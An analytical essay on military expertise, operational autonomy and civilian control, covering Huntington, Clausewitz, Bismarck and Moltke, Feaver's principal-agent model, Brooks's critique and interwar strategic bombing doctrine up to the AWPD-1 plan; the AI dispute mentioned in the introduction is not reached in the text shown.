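# Military expertise, operational autonomy and political responsibility, from airpower to AI

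## What is operational autonomy, and why would expertise justify it?

Operational autonomy is the freedom to decide how to carry out a military task, within goals that someone else has set. Armed forces in democracies have long claimed it, arguing that they have expertise in fighting that politicians lack. Elected leaders still choose the goals and therefore bear political responsibility, which is the duty to answer to the public for a decision and its consequences, and to lose office over them if necessary.

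The American political scientist Samuel Huntington gave this arrangement its best-known defence in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Airpower has been one of its hardest tests, because bombing a city is a technical job with very large political effects. More recently, AI companies have come to know things about their systems that the armed forces using them do not. In 2026 one of them, Anthropic, quarrelled with the Pentagon over what the military could use its models for.

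### Where the operational decisions lie

Writers on war commonly sort its decisions into four levels. Policy settles what a war is for. Strategy matches means to that purpose. Operations are the campaigns that carry out a strategy in a particular theatre, and tactics are how units fight the individual engagements of a campaign.

The American war in Afghanistan illustrates all four. *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), by the political scientist Risa Brooks, describes the review of the war that President Barack Obama ordered in 2009. Obama's overarching policy goal was to stop foreign terrorists from attacking the United States. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO-led force, and other senior officers pushed for a strategy of "fully resourced counterinsurgency", which meant trying to defeat the insurgents by securing the population and supporting a government it would accept.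 Other strategies might have served the same goal. A commander following this one makes operational decisions about which districts to secure first and when to move troops to the next. Decisions about how a platoon searches a village are tactical.

"Operational" in "operational autonomy" covers more than the third level. It includes both operations and tactics, everything a commander would think of as the *how*. Its upper boundary is unclear. A review essay at Classics of Strategy, *The Soldier and the State*, reads Huntington as giving officers operational and tactical decisions and civilians policy and grand strategy. But Robert Atkinson, a law professor writing for the U.S. Army War College, quotes passages that complicate this division in *The Limits of Military Officers’ Duty to Obey Civilian Orders* (2015). Huntington counts strategy as part of the officer's expertise, then concedes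 that strategy and policy overlap considerably and that even the choice of a theatre of war involves politics. He is certain about the lower boundary, where he says a statesman has no business deciding whether battalions in combat should advance or retreat.

The troop numbers at issue in 2009 fell where operational and political decisions overlap. McChrystal saw them as a requirement of the campaign plan, but the president would have to defend the same commitment to Congress and the voters.

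### The officer as a professional

Huntington took up the old problem that a country needs a military strong enough to protect it, but a military that strong could turn on the country. His answer begins with the claim that officers belong to a profession in the same sense as doctors and lawyers do. *The Armed Forces Officer*, published by the US National Defense University's press in 2017, still presents his three marks of a profession: expertise, responsibility and corporateness.

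The officer's expertise is the "management of violence", which means planning, organising and directing a force that uses it. Huntington confined the profession to the officer corps because a rifleman uses violence but does not manage it.

Responsibility, as a mark of a profession, means that its members owe their skill to a client, which for the military is the state. In Kjetil Enstad's summary of Huntington, officers provide a service essential to the state's existence, and they must do so with professional judgement and without political interest of their own. A brilliant commander who fought for whichever side paid more would have the expertise but lack this responsibility.

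Corporateness means that officers form a body that sets its own standards and disciplines its own members. An article in Joint Force Quarterly (NDU Press, 2015) warns that when bureaucracy erodes professionalism, members can develop a "trade union mentality" and put loyalty to the organisation ahead of loyalty to the society it serves.

Huntington describes two ways civilians can control such a body. Under subjective control, they remake the military in the image of society, as Peter Kasurak's *Huntington in Canada* (2020) puts it. Huntington thought this would lose battles because it makes officers defer to civilians on military questions. Under objective control, civilians recognise an independent military sphere and give a professional officer corps autonomy within it. In return, the officers keep out of politics and serve any group that holds legitimate authority. The essay at Classics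 of Strategy calls this a bargain, which seems right, since each side gives something up.

Huntington wanted officers to be "politically sterile and neutral" as their half of the bargain, and Brooks shows that he meant this strictly. Officers were to stay out of party politics and public advocacy, and also to keep political considerations separate from their professional analysis of military problems.

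It is less obvious why autonomy should make officers obedient. In theory, officers who live apart from politics and are promoted by their own profession's standards come to see taking sides as unprofessional. They also have less to gain from taking sides if politicians leave the profession alone. Huntington distrusted constitutional rules as a substitute for this professionalism. In *Civilian Control and the Constitution*, an article reprinted in 2012, he argued that the framers of the US Constitution designed it expertly for the civilian control of their own century, and that for this reason it frustrates civilian control in the twentieth.

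Huntington's view was not the consensus when his book appeared in 1957. Brooks places the book in an older American dispute between followers of two generals, Emory Upton and John McAuley Palmer. Upton admired the Prussian system and wanted professional soldiers to have authority over military operations. Palmer thought that a professional monopoly on military leadership would break with the tradition of the citizen-soldier. Huntington sided with Upton, and some readers thought his praise of Prussia glorified militarism. Scholars now call his view the "normal theory" of civil-military relations.

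### The argument, premise by premise

Atkinson summarizes Huntington's argument as a rule that the less competent should defer to the more competent. In this account, officers are more competent about military means and civilian leaders about the ends of state action, so civilians should defer on means and officers on ends. This summary omits the claims about effectiveness and obedience that make autonomy attractive to a government. The fuller argument, with those claims included, is as follows.

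1. Fighting a war well takes knowledge that officers have and civilian leaders lack. (Empirical)
2. Civilian interference in the use of that knowledge makes forces less effective. (Empirical)
3. Officers who have autonomy in their own field stay politically neutral and obey the lawful government. (Empirical)
4. The goals of a war are for civilians to set. (Moral)
5. So officers choose the means and answer for their competence, while civilians answer for the consequences. (Conclusion)

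Premise 1 is a comparison, and hardly anyone disputes it at the level of tactics. Huntington believed the gap was widening, and wrote in *Power, Expertise and the Military Profession* (1963) that technology was making the management of violence more skilled, complex and difficult. But the premise holds only if officers have real knowledge, not just rank and confidence. An air force's claim to expertise, for instance, is only as good as its doctrine, meaning its official beliefs about how its forces should fight.

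The second premise does not follow from the first. A minister may know far less than a general about artillery but far more about what an ally will tolerate, so his interference could improve the plan. Huntington's example is Hitler, who made decisions about individual battalions late in the Second World War. This is close to the most favourable case he could have picked, and it is little evidence about competent leaders who ask awkward questions. A proper test would compare campaigns that civilians directed closely with campaigns they left alone. Eliot Cohen has made a start on this in *Supreme Command*, which The Strategy Bridge's *Improving Advice and Earning Autonomy* discusses. He found that Lincoln and Churchill did well partly because they meddled.

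Premise 3 is a prediction about behaviour, though Huntington comes close to making it true by definition. Brooks points out that this is circular: if professional officers are apolitical by definition, an officer who plays politics was never a professional, and no case can count against the theory. The premise can be tested only by first measuring officers' autonomy and professional training, and then looking separately at what they do.

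The fourth premise looks moral, and I have marked it so, but Huntington also defends it as a matter of fact.

Political wisdom has no agreed measure, he says, so the officer must accept the statesman's superior wisdom "as a fact". Atkinson objects that this is often false, because a leader can hold legitimate authority without understanding the interests at stake, and an officer can understand them. Premise 4 is easier to defend as a claim about authority than as a claim about competence, to which every foolish president would be a counterexample. Voters gave the president the right to set the goals, and he keeps that right even when he uses it badly.

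Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion needs two more moral assumptions. One is Atkinson's rule that greater competence gives a person the right to decide. The other is that whoever sets the goal should bear the consequences of pursuing it, including the consequences of means he agreed not to interfere with. A defender can reply that the leader chose to use force, could have chosen otherwise, and can dismiss the general. That reply is fair if the leader understood roughly what the general would do, but it gets weaker the less he knew.

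Huntington's version of autonomy even allows for disobedience. He writes that professional standards justify it when a statesman orders something militarily absurd, on a matter strictly within the military realm and without political implications. Few real orders meet these conditions. Atkinson discusses General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and his deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, publicly challenged Shinseki's estimate of the force needed to occupy Iraq, but he neither resigned nor disobeyed. His estimate was a technical judgement, but the size of an occupying army also affects whether a government can win domestic support for a war, so even this dispute would not clearly fall under Huntington's exception.

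### Three senses of responsibility

The argument's conclusion depends on who is responsible for what, and the word "responsibility" has several meanings. Suppose a commander in Afghanistan approves an air strike on a house based on information that turns out to be wrong, and the strike kills a family.

Everyone whose acts helped cause the deaths is causally responsible for them, whether or not they were at fault. This includes the pilot, the commander, the analyst who misread the pictures and, more remotely, the president who sent the force.

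Political responsibility falls on the office-holders who must explain the deaths to the public and may lose their posts over them. It applies even if they did not know about the strike beforehand, because its purpose is to ensure that someone voters can remove has to answer for the deaths.

Legal liability depends on what the law forbids, what each person knew, and what a court can prove. Voters may still vote the government out over a strike for which a court finds nobody liable. A junior officer can also be convicted without political consequences for anyone.

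The officer who "answers for competence" in the conclusion above answers in a different sense, to his superiors and his profession, and the usual penalty is the loss of his command. This accountability is close to Huntington's second mark of a profession. It is narrower than accountability to the public, since a competent officer can satisfy it even in a war that goes badly.

### Moltke, Bismarck and the siege of Paris

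The claim that politics should stay out of operations once a war begins is older than Huntington. Its classic advocate is Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian General Staff in the Franco-German War of 1870–71, who held that strategy works towards the ends of policy but is independent of policy in its choice of means. An earlier Prussian general, Carl von Clausewitz, had taught otherwise. *The Prussian Triangle of Leadership in the Face of a People's War*, a chapter first printed in 1997, recalls his view that war has its own "grammar" but not its own logic, that policy gives war its aim and character, and that it would be absurd to let a commander run a war on purely military considerations.

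The quarrel came to a head while the German armies were besieging Paris. Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's prime minister and foreign minister, wanted a formal peace before other great powers could intervene, which had made him impatient earlier in the siege for the shelling to begin. But according to *The Struggle for Civilian or Military Control of the War against France*, at German History in Documents and Images, he was less interested than Moltke in continuing the bombardment, starving the Parisians or staging a victory parade on the Champs-Élysées. Both men were willing to shell the city, but they disagreed about what the shelling was for and who should decide.

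In *Versailles*, a chapter of his memoirs (1905), Bismarck complains of a military "boycott" and says he overheard General von Podbielski and Albrecht von Roon, the war minister, discussing the arrangements for keeping him away from military councils.

A letter Bismarck sent to King Wilhelm I in December 1870 shows what this meant in practice. The General Staff planned to write to General Louis Trochu, the French governor of Paris, once news arrived that Orléans had fallen. Bismarck hinted at his doubts to a staff officer that morning and expected to put his real objections to the king before anything went out. By the time he sent word to stop the letter to Trochu, it had already left for the outposts. He thought the French would misunderstand and abuse any German approach, and he disliked the use of French, which put German officers at a disadvantage. He then asked the king to have him consulted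 in all military talks that touched on politics and to let him question the General Staff about the military situation.

Bismarck asked only for a voice and for information, not for command of the siege. But even a letter from one army to another, which is routine military business, was in this case also diplomacy. Moltke's military judgement was also partly political. Michael Howard writes that Moltke regarded France as the hereditary foe and thought Prussia could never be safe until France had lost all power to do harm. That is a view about the purpose of a war, and a commander who holds it will want to fight on past the point where a minister would settle.

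Atkinson quotes Huntington's description of Bismarck and Moltke as the symbols of the modern division between statesman and soldier, two roles that Napoleon had combined. They are an odd choice, because they fought bitterly over where the division lay. The case also lacks the accountability to voters found in a democracy, since Bismarck answered to a king and no electorate could remove him.

### A general as "technician"

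American officers learn Huntington's division early. Brooks quotes Major General William Rapp, a former commandant of the Army War College, who says that soldiers have grown up on its logic since they were junior lieutenants. According to Kasurak, the Canadian forces have also argued for objective control, in their case since 1963, though Canadian politicians have mostly paid little attention.

The theory also shapes how officers plan. In 2015 Martin Dempsey, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that officers spend decades learning to start from a clear objective, build a campaign to reach it, draw up high-, medium- and low-risk courses of action, and pick the middle one. Elected officials, he said, instead ask what the options are before settling on an objective. An officer who expects to be given the objective first may well take the president's questions for indecision or meddling.

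Surveys suggest that many officers think they are owed autonomy. Brooks reports that majorities in a 1998 survey by the Triangle Institute for Security Studies and in Heidi Urben's 2009 survey of army officers thought military leaders should insist on their judgement about which units to send abroad. Under Huntington's theory, they should advise and then accept the decision. The share of elite veterans who thought an officer could properly resign over an "unwise" order rose from 28 percent in the late 1990s to 63 percent in 2013. These results do not prove that Huntington's theory caused the opinions. Any large organisation dislikes interference, but Brooks argues that the theory turns this dislike into a belief that interference is illegitimate.

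McChrystal's recollection of the 2009 review fits that description. According to accounts reported by Brooks, military leaders played down the political and strategic limits on a counterinsurgency and showed little interest in other ways of reaching Obama's goal. They also sought support for their plan from allies in Congress and the press, and seemed dismayed when the public thought they were limiting the president's options. In a 2019 interview, McChrystal said that perhaps he should have avoided the controversy and gone ahead with fewer troops, but he felt that his only choice had been to ask for more. He saw the war as the civilian leadership's responsibility and himself as a "technician" who needed the troops to achieve his operational objectives.

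He was right about who was politically responsible. Causal responsibility is harder to divide between a general and a president, because the general's advice is one influence on the president's decision. The technical need also depended on policy more than it sounds, because the troop request followed from the operational objectives, which followed from a counterinsurgency that McChrystal and his colleagues had themselves recommended.

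## Can military operations be separated from politics?

The plan behind McChrystal's troop request already contained a view of what the war was for, as Clausewitz thought every serious war plan did. In Book VIII, chapter 6B of *On War*, he argues that politics shapes the plans for wars and campaigns, and often for battles, though he grants that it does not decide where a sentry stands or when a patrol makes its rounds.

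### The "purely military" plan

Clausewitz argues that a war plan needs a single point of view. If a soldier, an administrator and a politician each plan by their own standards, the war has no consistent aim. Policy has to supply that point of view, because it already reconciles the state's various interests and the war serves policy. Politics could stop mattering once fighting began only in a war to the death waged out of pure hatred, and real wars are seldom like that. He therefore calls it irrational to ask soldiers for a purely military opinion on a war plan. He thinks it even more absurd to give a general the available means and let him draw up a purely military plan from them.

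Huntington accepted that military and political matters overlap. According to Brooks, he wanted an officer facing a decision with both elements to work out the military solution first, then alter it as needed on the advice of political advisers. This is close to the procedure that Clausewitz rejects, and the German plan of 1914 shows what can go wrong with it. The General Staff sent its main attack through neutral Belgium for military reasons, and the invasion helped bring Britain into the war. When the Kaiser asked at the last moment to send the army east against Russia instead, it was too late to alter the military solution. The chief of staff, a nephew of the older Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men.

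Clausewitz's argument for political control of war depends on political leaders understanding war. He compares a statesman who does not understand it to someone who speaks a foreign language badly and says something he did not intend. Clausewitz also assumes that policy represents the interests of the whole community. He deliberately leaves aside the ambition and vanity of rulers, but a democracy has to take them into account. A president who delays an offensive until after an election, for example, is making a political decision, but not obviously the kind that Clausewitz thought should direct war.

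Clausewitz recommended putting the commander-in-chief in the cabinet. In J.J. Graham's 1873 translation, the purpose is to let the commander take part in the cabinet's decisions. In the standard modern translation, by Michael Howard and Peter Paret, it is to let the cabinet take part in the commander's decisions. Howard and Paret follow the first German edition, which a later editor altered. Anyone who quotes Clausewitz in favour of giving generals a bigger say in policy may therefore be quoting words that the editor changed.

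Some officers have agreed with Clausewitz in rejecting purely military plans. *Purely Military Advice*, a study of how two presidents and their generals argued over sending more troops to Iraq in 2007 and to Afghanistan in 2009, concludes that politicians do not need purely military advice. It also argues that officers at the operational level are responsible for understanding a war's political aims. A defender of autonomy can still treat sentries, patrols and Huntington's example of battalions in combat as purely military matters, but this is a much smaller sphere of military decisions than Huntington wanted.

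### Cohen's unequal dialogue

Eliot Cohen's *Supreme Command* (2002) proposes an "unequal dialogue" as a way for a leader who has never commanded troops to ensure that policy directs the military plan. The leader and the generals argue openly and repeatedly, including about operational detail, but the leader has the final say. The leader can know less than the generals about moving a division, but needs to keep asking questions until the assumptions behind the plan come out.

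In the Afghan case, Obama might have asked which districts McChrystal would give up if he got half the troops, and how that would affect the goal of stopping terrorist attacks. Huntington's theory leaves the first question to the general and the second to the president, but the president cannot answer the second without knowing the answer to the first. James Golby and Mara Karlin, whom Brooks quotes, argue more generally that even choosing a political objective requires a detailed understanding of likely costs, troop commitments, duration and the chances of success. If they are right, leaders cannot set a goal and then leave the rest to the military, because they have to learn what force can achieve as part of choosing the goal.

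*Effective Advice in Decisions for War* applies a similar idea to the period before a war. It blames many recent failures on inaccurate prewar assessments, and argues that objective control makes accurate assessments harder. Its alternative, "Open Debate", would bring expertise from several institutions into a high-level discussion between civilian and military leaders. This would keep a leader from depending on one general's answers, which is a weak point in Cohen's account.

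A more serious weakness in Cohen's evidence is that all four leaders he studies, Abraham Lincoln, Georges Clemenceau, Winston Churchill and David Ben-Gurion, won their wars. Their cases show that a leader can question generals closely and still win, so interference does not always ruin a campaign. But they do not show that the questioning caused the victories, and Hitler interfered at least as closely and lost.

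A further, practical objection is that questions from a president's office tend to turn into orders. Robert Gates, Obama's defense secretary until 2011, complained that the White House took "micromanagement and operational meddling to a new level". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Strategic Planning for the Next President, Part One* (2016) quotes Gates to support its view that Obama made his own difficulties worse by centralising decisions. Obama's defenders attributed those difficulties to a complicated world. Cohen could accept Gates's complaint and keep most of his own argument, since he asks the leader to argue with senior commanders in person. An aide who telephones a field headquarters to ask why a unit has not moved is not having that kind of argument, and the commander may well move the unit just to end the calls.

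### An operational level without politics

Huntington said that officers should have a sphere of their own. In *Alien* (2009), Justin Kelly, a retired Australian brigadier, and Michael Brennan say that the US Army gave them one in 1982. They blame a single manual, *Field Manual 100-5*, for introducing English-speaking armies to a separate "operational level of war" that included the planning and conduct of campaigns.

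Their argument begins with kings, who once led their armies in person and decided whether, where and for how long to fight. As armies grew and spread out, rulers could no longer watch them, so they gave a distant commander objectives, geographical limits and resources, and he arranged the battles within those limits. After the First World War, Soviet theorists developed "operational art", the skill of combining tactical actions into an operation with a single purpose. In the Soviet version, strategy set the campaign plan, and operational art only had to reach particular objectives within it.

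The American version moved the campaign plan down to the military commander. Kelly and Brennan say this reduced political leaders to "strategic sponsors", who set a goal, pay for the forces and wait for victory. They think the result has been an army that is very good at winning battles, but these do not always help to win the war. They want political leaders and their strategic staffs to take back campaign design, and operational art to return to dealing mainly with tactics. War Room's *The Leavenworth Heresy*, which returned to their critique ten years later, notes that the American doctrine kept policymakers out of military activities, perhaps deliberately.

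In a related criticism, the historian Hew Strachan argues, in Brooks's summary, that military organisations commonly put operational objectives ahead of strategic and political ones. Strachan (2014), in *Strategy and the operational level of war*, begins with the end of McChrystal's command. In June 2010 Obama recalled and dismissed him after a *Rolling Stone* article quoted McChrystal and his circle disparaging the US ambassador in Kabul, among others. The president could evidently remove a general, but he did so over remarks in a magazine rather than over the troop request that had narrowed his choices the year before.

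Kelly and Brennan's case has some gaps. The United States had already failed in Vietnam when the 1982 manual came out, so the manual cannot explain that failure. They also list Iraq, Somalia, Rwanda, Bosnia, Kosovo, Afghanistan and East Timor as failures of strategy at the very least, although the outcomes were very different, and they compare none of them with a campaign that politicians designed. They cite Clausewitz to support involving politicians in the "minute-to-minute conduct of war", but the passage they quote is about planning.

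Defenders of operational art point out that someone has to connect strategy to battles. openDemocracy's *Operational Art and Modern American Strategy* describes it as the coordination of battles and campaigns to further strategic objectives set by national policy. Kelly and Brennan's own history supports this defence, because rulers gave up direct command when armies became too large for them to supervise, and armies have not become easier to supervise since. Jackson (2014), in *Surrogate*, replied to them that operational art had "adopted" strategy rather than devoured it. If so, the blame falls partly on whoever had neglected strategy, and not only on the soldiers.

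An article in Military Strategy Magazine distinguishes two reasons for keeping politicians out of operations. The constitutional reason concerns who may decide what, and the strategic reason is that wars go better that way. The article accepts both for the Cold War but only the constitutional one for today's conflicts, many of which are political even at the tactical level. A lieutenant who chooses which village elder to meet in a divided Afghan district is taking a side in local politics, whether he knows it or not. In such a war, even patrols serve political purposes, although Clausewitz wrote that political considerations do not determine how patrols are used. The article therefore argues that influence should run both ways, with policymakers engaging in the political side of operations and quite junior officers contributing to policy.

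### Officers as agents

In *Armed Servants* (2003), Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applies economists' model of employers and employees to civilian leaders and the military, without first drawing a line between military and political matters. The civilian leadership is the principal, which delegates a task. The military is the agent, which carries out the task but has its own interests and knows more than the principal about what it is doing.

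As Feaver uses the terms, an agent is "working" when it does the task as the principal wants and "shirking" when it follows its own preferences instead. Suppose a president wants a city captured slowly to spare its inhabitants, but the general would rather use heavy artillery and lose fewer soldiers. If the general quietly does it his way, he is shirking, even if he works hard and means well. Slow compliance, leaks and slanted advice can also be shirking. "Monitoring" is whatever the principal does to find out whether the agent is shirking, such as demanding reports, sending inspectors or requiring permission in advance. "Punishment" is what the agent suffers if caught, such as a reprimand, a lost promotion or dismissal.

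Suppose the general gains 3 from shirking and faces a penalty of 10 if he is caught. If the chance of detection is 0.2, his expected penalty is 0.2 × 10 = 2, which is less than 3, so he gains by shirking. If the chance is 0.5, the expected penalty is 5, so he loses by shirking. The break-even chance of detection is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3.

A president who looked only at this calculation would monitor as closely as possible. But monitoring also takes up staff and attention, and operations slow down while commanders wait for permission. Suppose these burdens reduce the president's payoff by 1 under light monitoring and by 4 under close monitoring.

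| | Light monitoring | Close monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| General's expected punishment | 2 | 5 |
| General's choice, if shirking gains him 3 | Shirks | Works |
| Cost of monitoring to the president | 1 | 4 |
| President's total cost, if shirking does 6 of harm | 7 | 4 |
| President's total cost, if shirking does 2 of harm | 3 | 4 |

A sensible president monitors the military closely when shirking would do serious harm and tolerates some shirking when the harm would be small. Close monitoring burdens him by 3 units more than light monitoring, so he should choose it only if it prevents more than 3 units of harm. A president with no particular faith in the profession's virtue can therefore have good reason to grant operational autonomy, as long as the decisions he delegates cannot do much political damage.

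The threat of punishment must also be believable. Dismissing a popular general in wartime is politically damaging for the president, and the general knows it. If he thinks the president would punish him only half the time after catching him, the expected penalty under close monitoring falls to 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, and shirking is again his better option. The president then bears the burden of monitoring and still suffers the harm from shirking.

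In the model, Huntington's theory is another way to reduce shirking. Feaver's president raises the chance of detection, while Huntington wants to lower the gain from shirking by training officers to see disobedience as unprofessional. If the gain fell from 3 to 1, light monitoring would be enough. Feaver thought the Cold War record was evidence that professionalism does not have this effect. Brooks reports Feaver's finding that professional American officers still shirked and that politicians still monitored them, which should not have been necessary if each side had kept to its own sphere. A defender of Huntington could reply that the officers would have shirked more without their training, which Feaver's finding does not rule out.

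The main difficulty with the model is telling shirking from honest judgement. The general who shells the city can say that street fighting was impossible without artillery. The president hired him for his expertise and may lack the knowledge to contradict him. Better monitoring may therefore require a second expert, who will also have interests.

### The right to be wrong

Feaver also makes the moral claim that civilians have a right to be wrong. Officers can estimate a risk, but elected leaders decide whether the country should take it, and they may overrule military advice even when it is sound. If they choose badly, voters can replace them. An officer who prevents the government from making a mistake also takes the decision away from the people entitled to make it.

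Many American officers do not seem to accept that civilians have a right to be wrong. Feaver calls the contrary belief "McMasterism", after a distorted reading of H.R. McMaster's book about the Vietnam War. It holds that officers have a right to insist that civilians follow their advice, and a duty to resign if civilians do not. Some officers would go further than resigning. In a 2013 survey that Brooks cites, 23 percent of retired officers who had held senior positions said that an officer should resist carrying out an "unwise" order, even at the risk of a court-martial. The question concerned bad policy, which the right to be wrong protects, rather than criminal orders, which nearly everyone thinks an officer should refuse.

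The sociologist James Burk offers a better argument for officers' discretion than their superior wisdom. He argues that obedience cannot be responsible if it is blind. If we hold officers morally responsible for what they do, they must have some freedom to judge it. But discretion includes the freedom to choose wrongly, so a society that grants it must expect officers to choose wrongly sometimes.

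This sets a moral limit on obedience but does not give officers a veto over policy. Andrew Milburn, whom Brooks also discusses, goes much further. He thinks an officer must disobey an order that is likely to harm the nation, the military or his subordinates, unless the benefits clearly outweigh the harm. Almost every order in combat is likely to harm subordinates, so an officer applying Milburn's test would have to weigh their lives against the operation's political value, which is the judgement elections are supposed to settle. Brooks also presents the reply that the officer's client is the American polity, whose interest in civilian control is more fundamental than its interest in any one good decision.

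Feaver's claim also has a limit. Voters can correct only the mistakes they find out about, and only afterwards. The right to be wrong is a principle about who in a government should decide, and it offers much less reassurance to people outside the electorate, such as the residents of a foreign city that the government bombards.

### Civilian authority without civilian control

An army may obey every order and still fight a war that its government would not have chosen. Brooks therefore distinguishes civilian authority from civilian control, which Huntington treats as the same thing. Civilians have authority when the military defers to their decisions, but they have control, in her fuller sense, only when military activity also advances their political goals. Huntington's "objective control" can secure civilian authority while weakening control in Brooks's sense, because it discourages civilians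 from looking closely at what the military does.

This is the second of three paradoxes that Brooks finds in Huntington's theory. The first is that officers who believe they are apolitical by definition may fail to notice the political effects of what they do. Gregory Foster surveyed officers over six years of teaching at the National Defense University, and more than a third did not think that mass resignations in protest at an administration's policy would be a crisis in civil-military relations.

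Her main evidence for the second paradox comes from Donald Trump's first term, when the president delegated broad authority to commanders and went months without talking to those in Iraq and Afghanistan. In October 2017 the military command in Afghanistan began to keep casualty figures and measures of the Afghan security forces' performance secret. In April 2019 it decided to stop regularly assessing how much of the population the Taliban controlled in each district. John Sopko, the special inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, said that almost every measure of success or failure had become classified or no longer existed. The military answered variously that the measures were not useful, that publishing them would damage national security, or that the information was available elsewhere.

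Brooks argues that the missing data may have made the war look better than it was and made it harder to tell whether operations served Trump's aim of reducing the American role. For the classified figures, this argument is more convincing about the public than about the president, because voters could not see the figures but Trump could have asked for them. The district assessments are a stronger case, because once the command stopped making them, Trump had no new ones to ask for. In Trump's defence, a president who delegates has made a decision of his own. Brooks can reply that this decision settles who is responsible but leaves the president no better informed about what he is responsible for.

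The third paradox is that Huntington's norms produce officers who are skilled at battle but, Brooks thinks, can make a country worse at strategy. When civilians refuse the resources that commanders ask for, the commanders may make do with less without questioning whether the goal is still achievable, or press publicly for more, as the advocates of the Afghan troop increase did. If the war goes badly, they can say that the politicians did not give them what they needed, and the public may well believe them. In a 2013 survey, 83 percent of civilians agreed that in wartime the president should basically follow the generals' advice.

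Robert Williams, a historian at Army University Press, extends the complaint to peacetime in Small Wars Journal's *It's Time to Ditch Huntington* (2025). He describes a loop in which the US Army chooses the kind of war it wants to prepare for, builds expertise in it, designs its own tests, and takes success in those tests as proof that it chose correctly. After Vietnam it concentrated on large conventional battles, which served it well in the Gulf War of 1991 but left it unprepared for the insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan. Williams overreaches when he attributes America's failure to win long wars since 1945 largely to Huntington's influence, because *The Soldier and the State* did not appear until 1957, and powerful enemies and weak allies can also cause defeat. The loop is a better argument than the history because it bears directly on the premise that officers have the relevant expertise,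 by showing that an army can be expert in a different kind of war from the one it has to fight.

### Hooker's defence of the military

Some of these criticisms suggest that the military has escaped civilian control. Richard Hooker, then a serving US Army colonel, called that alarm "badly overwrought" in *Soldiers of the State* (2003), pointing to the controls that civilians already have. The president can remove any senior officer without giving a reason. Congress must approve promotions, and civilians decide budgets, pay, the structure of military organisations and even office furniture.

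Hooker also gives examples of civilians using their power. Under President Bill Clinton, whom the generals could supposedly defy, the government cut the armed forces well below the level that General Colin Powell had recommended, kept troops in Bosnia far beyond the original limits, and put off modernisation to pay for operations that the Joint Chiefs had often opposed. The chiefs argued their case, lost and carried out the decisions. Hooker admits that there have been real breaches, such as General Douglas MacArthur's insubordination under President Truman, and says nothing can justify anonymous officials attacking their civilian superiors in the press.

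Hooker describes what critics call a loss of control as a loss of political freedom of action. Civilians can make the military obey, but publicly rejecting its advice may hurt them politically. This is the problem of believable punishment in Feaver's model, viewed from the general's perspective. Hooker adds that politicians help create the problem by pressing senior officers to endorse their policies in public, which makes an officer's disagreement more valuable to the opposition.

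Hooker makes a good case against the claim that American officers disobey. His case is much less effective against Brooks's argument, because he defines civilian control as the degree to which civilians can enforce their authority, which Brooks calls authority. His examples are mostly about budgets, force levels and deployments, where civilians could see what they were getting. They don't show whether a president understood how his commanders were fighting in a particular district, or whether the fighting served his purpose.

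Hooker does not support Huntington's version of the bargain either. He distinguishes "separatists", who think officers should stay out of policymaking, from "fusionists", who think officers' participation is necessary and inevitable, and his history favours the fusionists. American officers have mostly given up party politics as their profession has developed, but Hooker calls their absence from the politics of defence policy largely a myth. On this view, the military deserves trust even though it has never kept to the separate sphere that was supposed to make it trustworthy.

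Other writers have tried to repair Huntington's theory. The best-known early alternative was *The Professional Soldier* (1960), by the sociologist Morris Janowitz. He agreed with Huntington that officers should avoid partisan activity but thought some other political roles were unavoidable, and he relied on education and a sense of military honour to limit those roles. *Saving Samuel Huntington and the Need for Pragmatic Civil–Military Relations* (Travis, 2017) combines ideas from both men into "pragmatic civilian control", in which leaders use objective control for certain conditions and operations and choose other ways of working together according to the circumstances and the kind of war.

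Travis's rule is sensible, since a tank battle in open desert leaves far more room for purely military judgement than a counterinsurgency does. But somebody has to decide which kind of war it is, and that decision is partly political. Obama and his commanders were arguing about this question in 2009, and he could have used Travis's rule to decide how closely to supervise the war only after they had settled the argument.

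## How sound was the expertise behind strategic bombing?

Huntington's first premise is that officers know things about fighting that civilian leaders do not. Between the world wars, airmen in several countries made this claim about strategic bombing, which is meant to defeat a country by attacking its economy, cities or morale rather than its forces in the field. They argued that it could decide a war and that only airmen understood how to do it, although nobody had yet fought a war this way.

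### What airmen claimed between the wars

Giulio Douhet, an Italian general, made the boldest version of the claim in *The Command of the Air* (1921). Aircraft could fly over armies and fortifications, and he thought no defence could reliably stop them. He argued that an air force should begin a war by destroying the enemy's aircraft on the ground, then attack cities with explosives, incendiaries and gas until the inhabitants made their government give up. Hugh Trenchard, who led Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF) through the 1920s, also expected bombing to have its greatest effect on morale. He wrote after the First World War that the moral effect of bombing outweighed the material effect by twenty to one, but no measurements supported this ratio.

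In the United States, General Billy Mitchell campaigned for an independent air force so publicly, and attacked his superiors so harshly, that a court-martial convicted him in 1925, and by Huntington's standards he was a poor professional. The officers who took up his cause at the Air Corps Tactical School, where the army taught its airmen doctrine, developed a more technical theory. They taught that the industries in an industrial economy depend on one another, so precise attacks on a few key ones would make the whole economy collapse. One of their examples was a flood in Pittsburgh that closed a factory making a special spring for propellers and held up aircraft production elsewhere. They expected bombers to do the same to an enemy's economy, flying high and in daylight, in formations with enough guns to defend themselves against fighters.

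All these theories supported the demand for independence. A ground commander has a good reason to control bombers that mainly help armies, but a bomber force that can win a war by itself needs its own commander and budget, and its officers need a say in choosing targets. The American theory was also hard to test in peacetime, because crews could practise aiming on a bombing range but could not find out whether bombing would make an economy collapse.

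### AWPD-1

In July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt asked what it would take to defeat the country's potential enemies. General Henry Arnold, the head of the Army Air Forces, gave the air part of the question to his new Air War Plans Division. According to *Airpower in 20th Century*, Arnold saw the coming war as a chance to prove that air power could win it, and most of the planners had taught at the Tactical School.

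The planners produced their plan, AWPD-1, in August 1941 (transcribed in *Victory Plan (Part B)* (2009)). They aimed to break down Germany's industrial and economic structure. They reasoned that the economy was under heavy strain because nearly 17 million German men were already fighting or making weapons. They thought an invasion was improbable within three years, and perhaps unnecessary if the bombing succeeded. They then chose 154 targets.

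| Target system | Targets | Bomber groups | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power stations | 50 | 32 | 2,240 |
| Railway yards and other key points | 30 | 19 | 1,330 |
| Canals and inland harbours | 17 | 11 | 770 |
| Synthetic oil plants | 27 | 17 | 1,190 |
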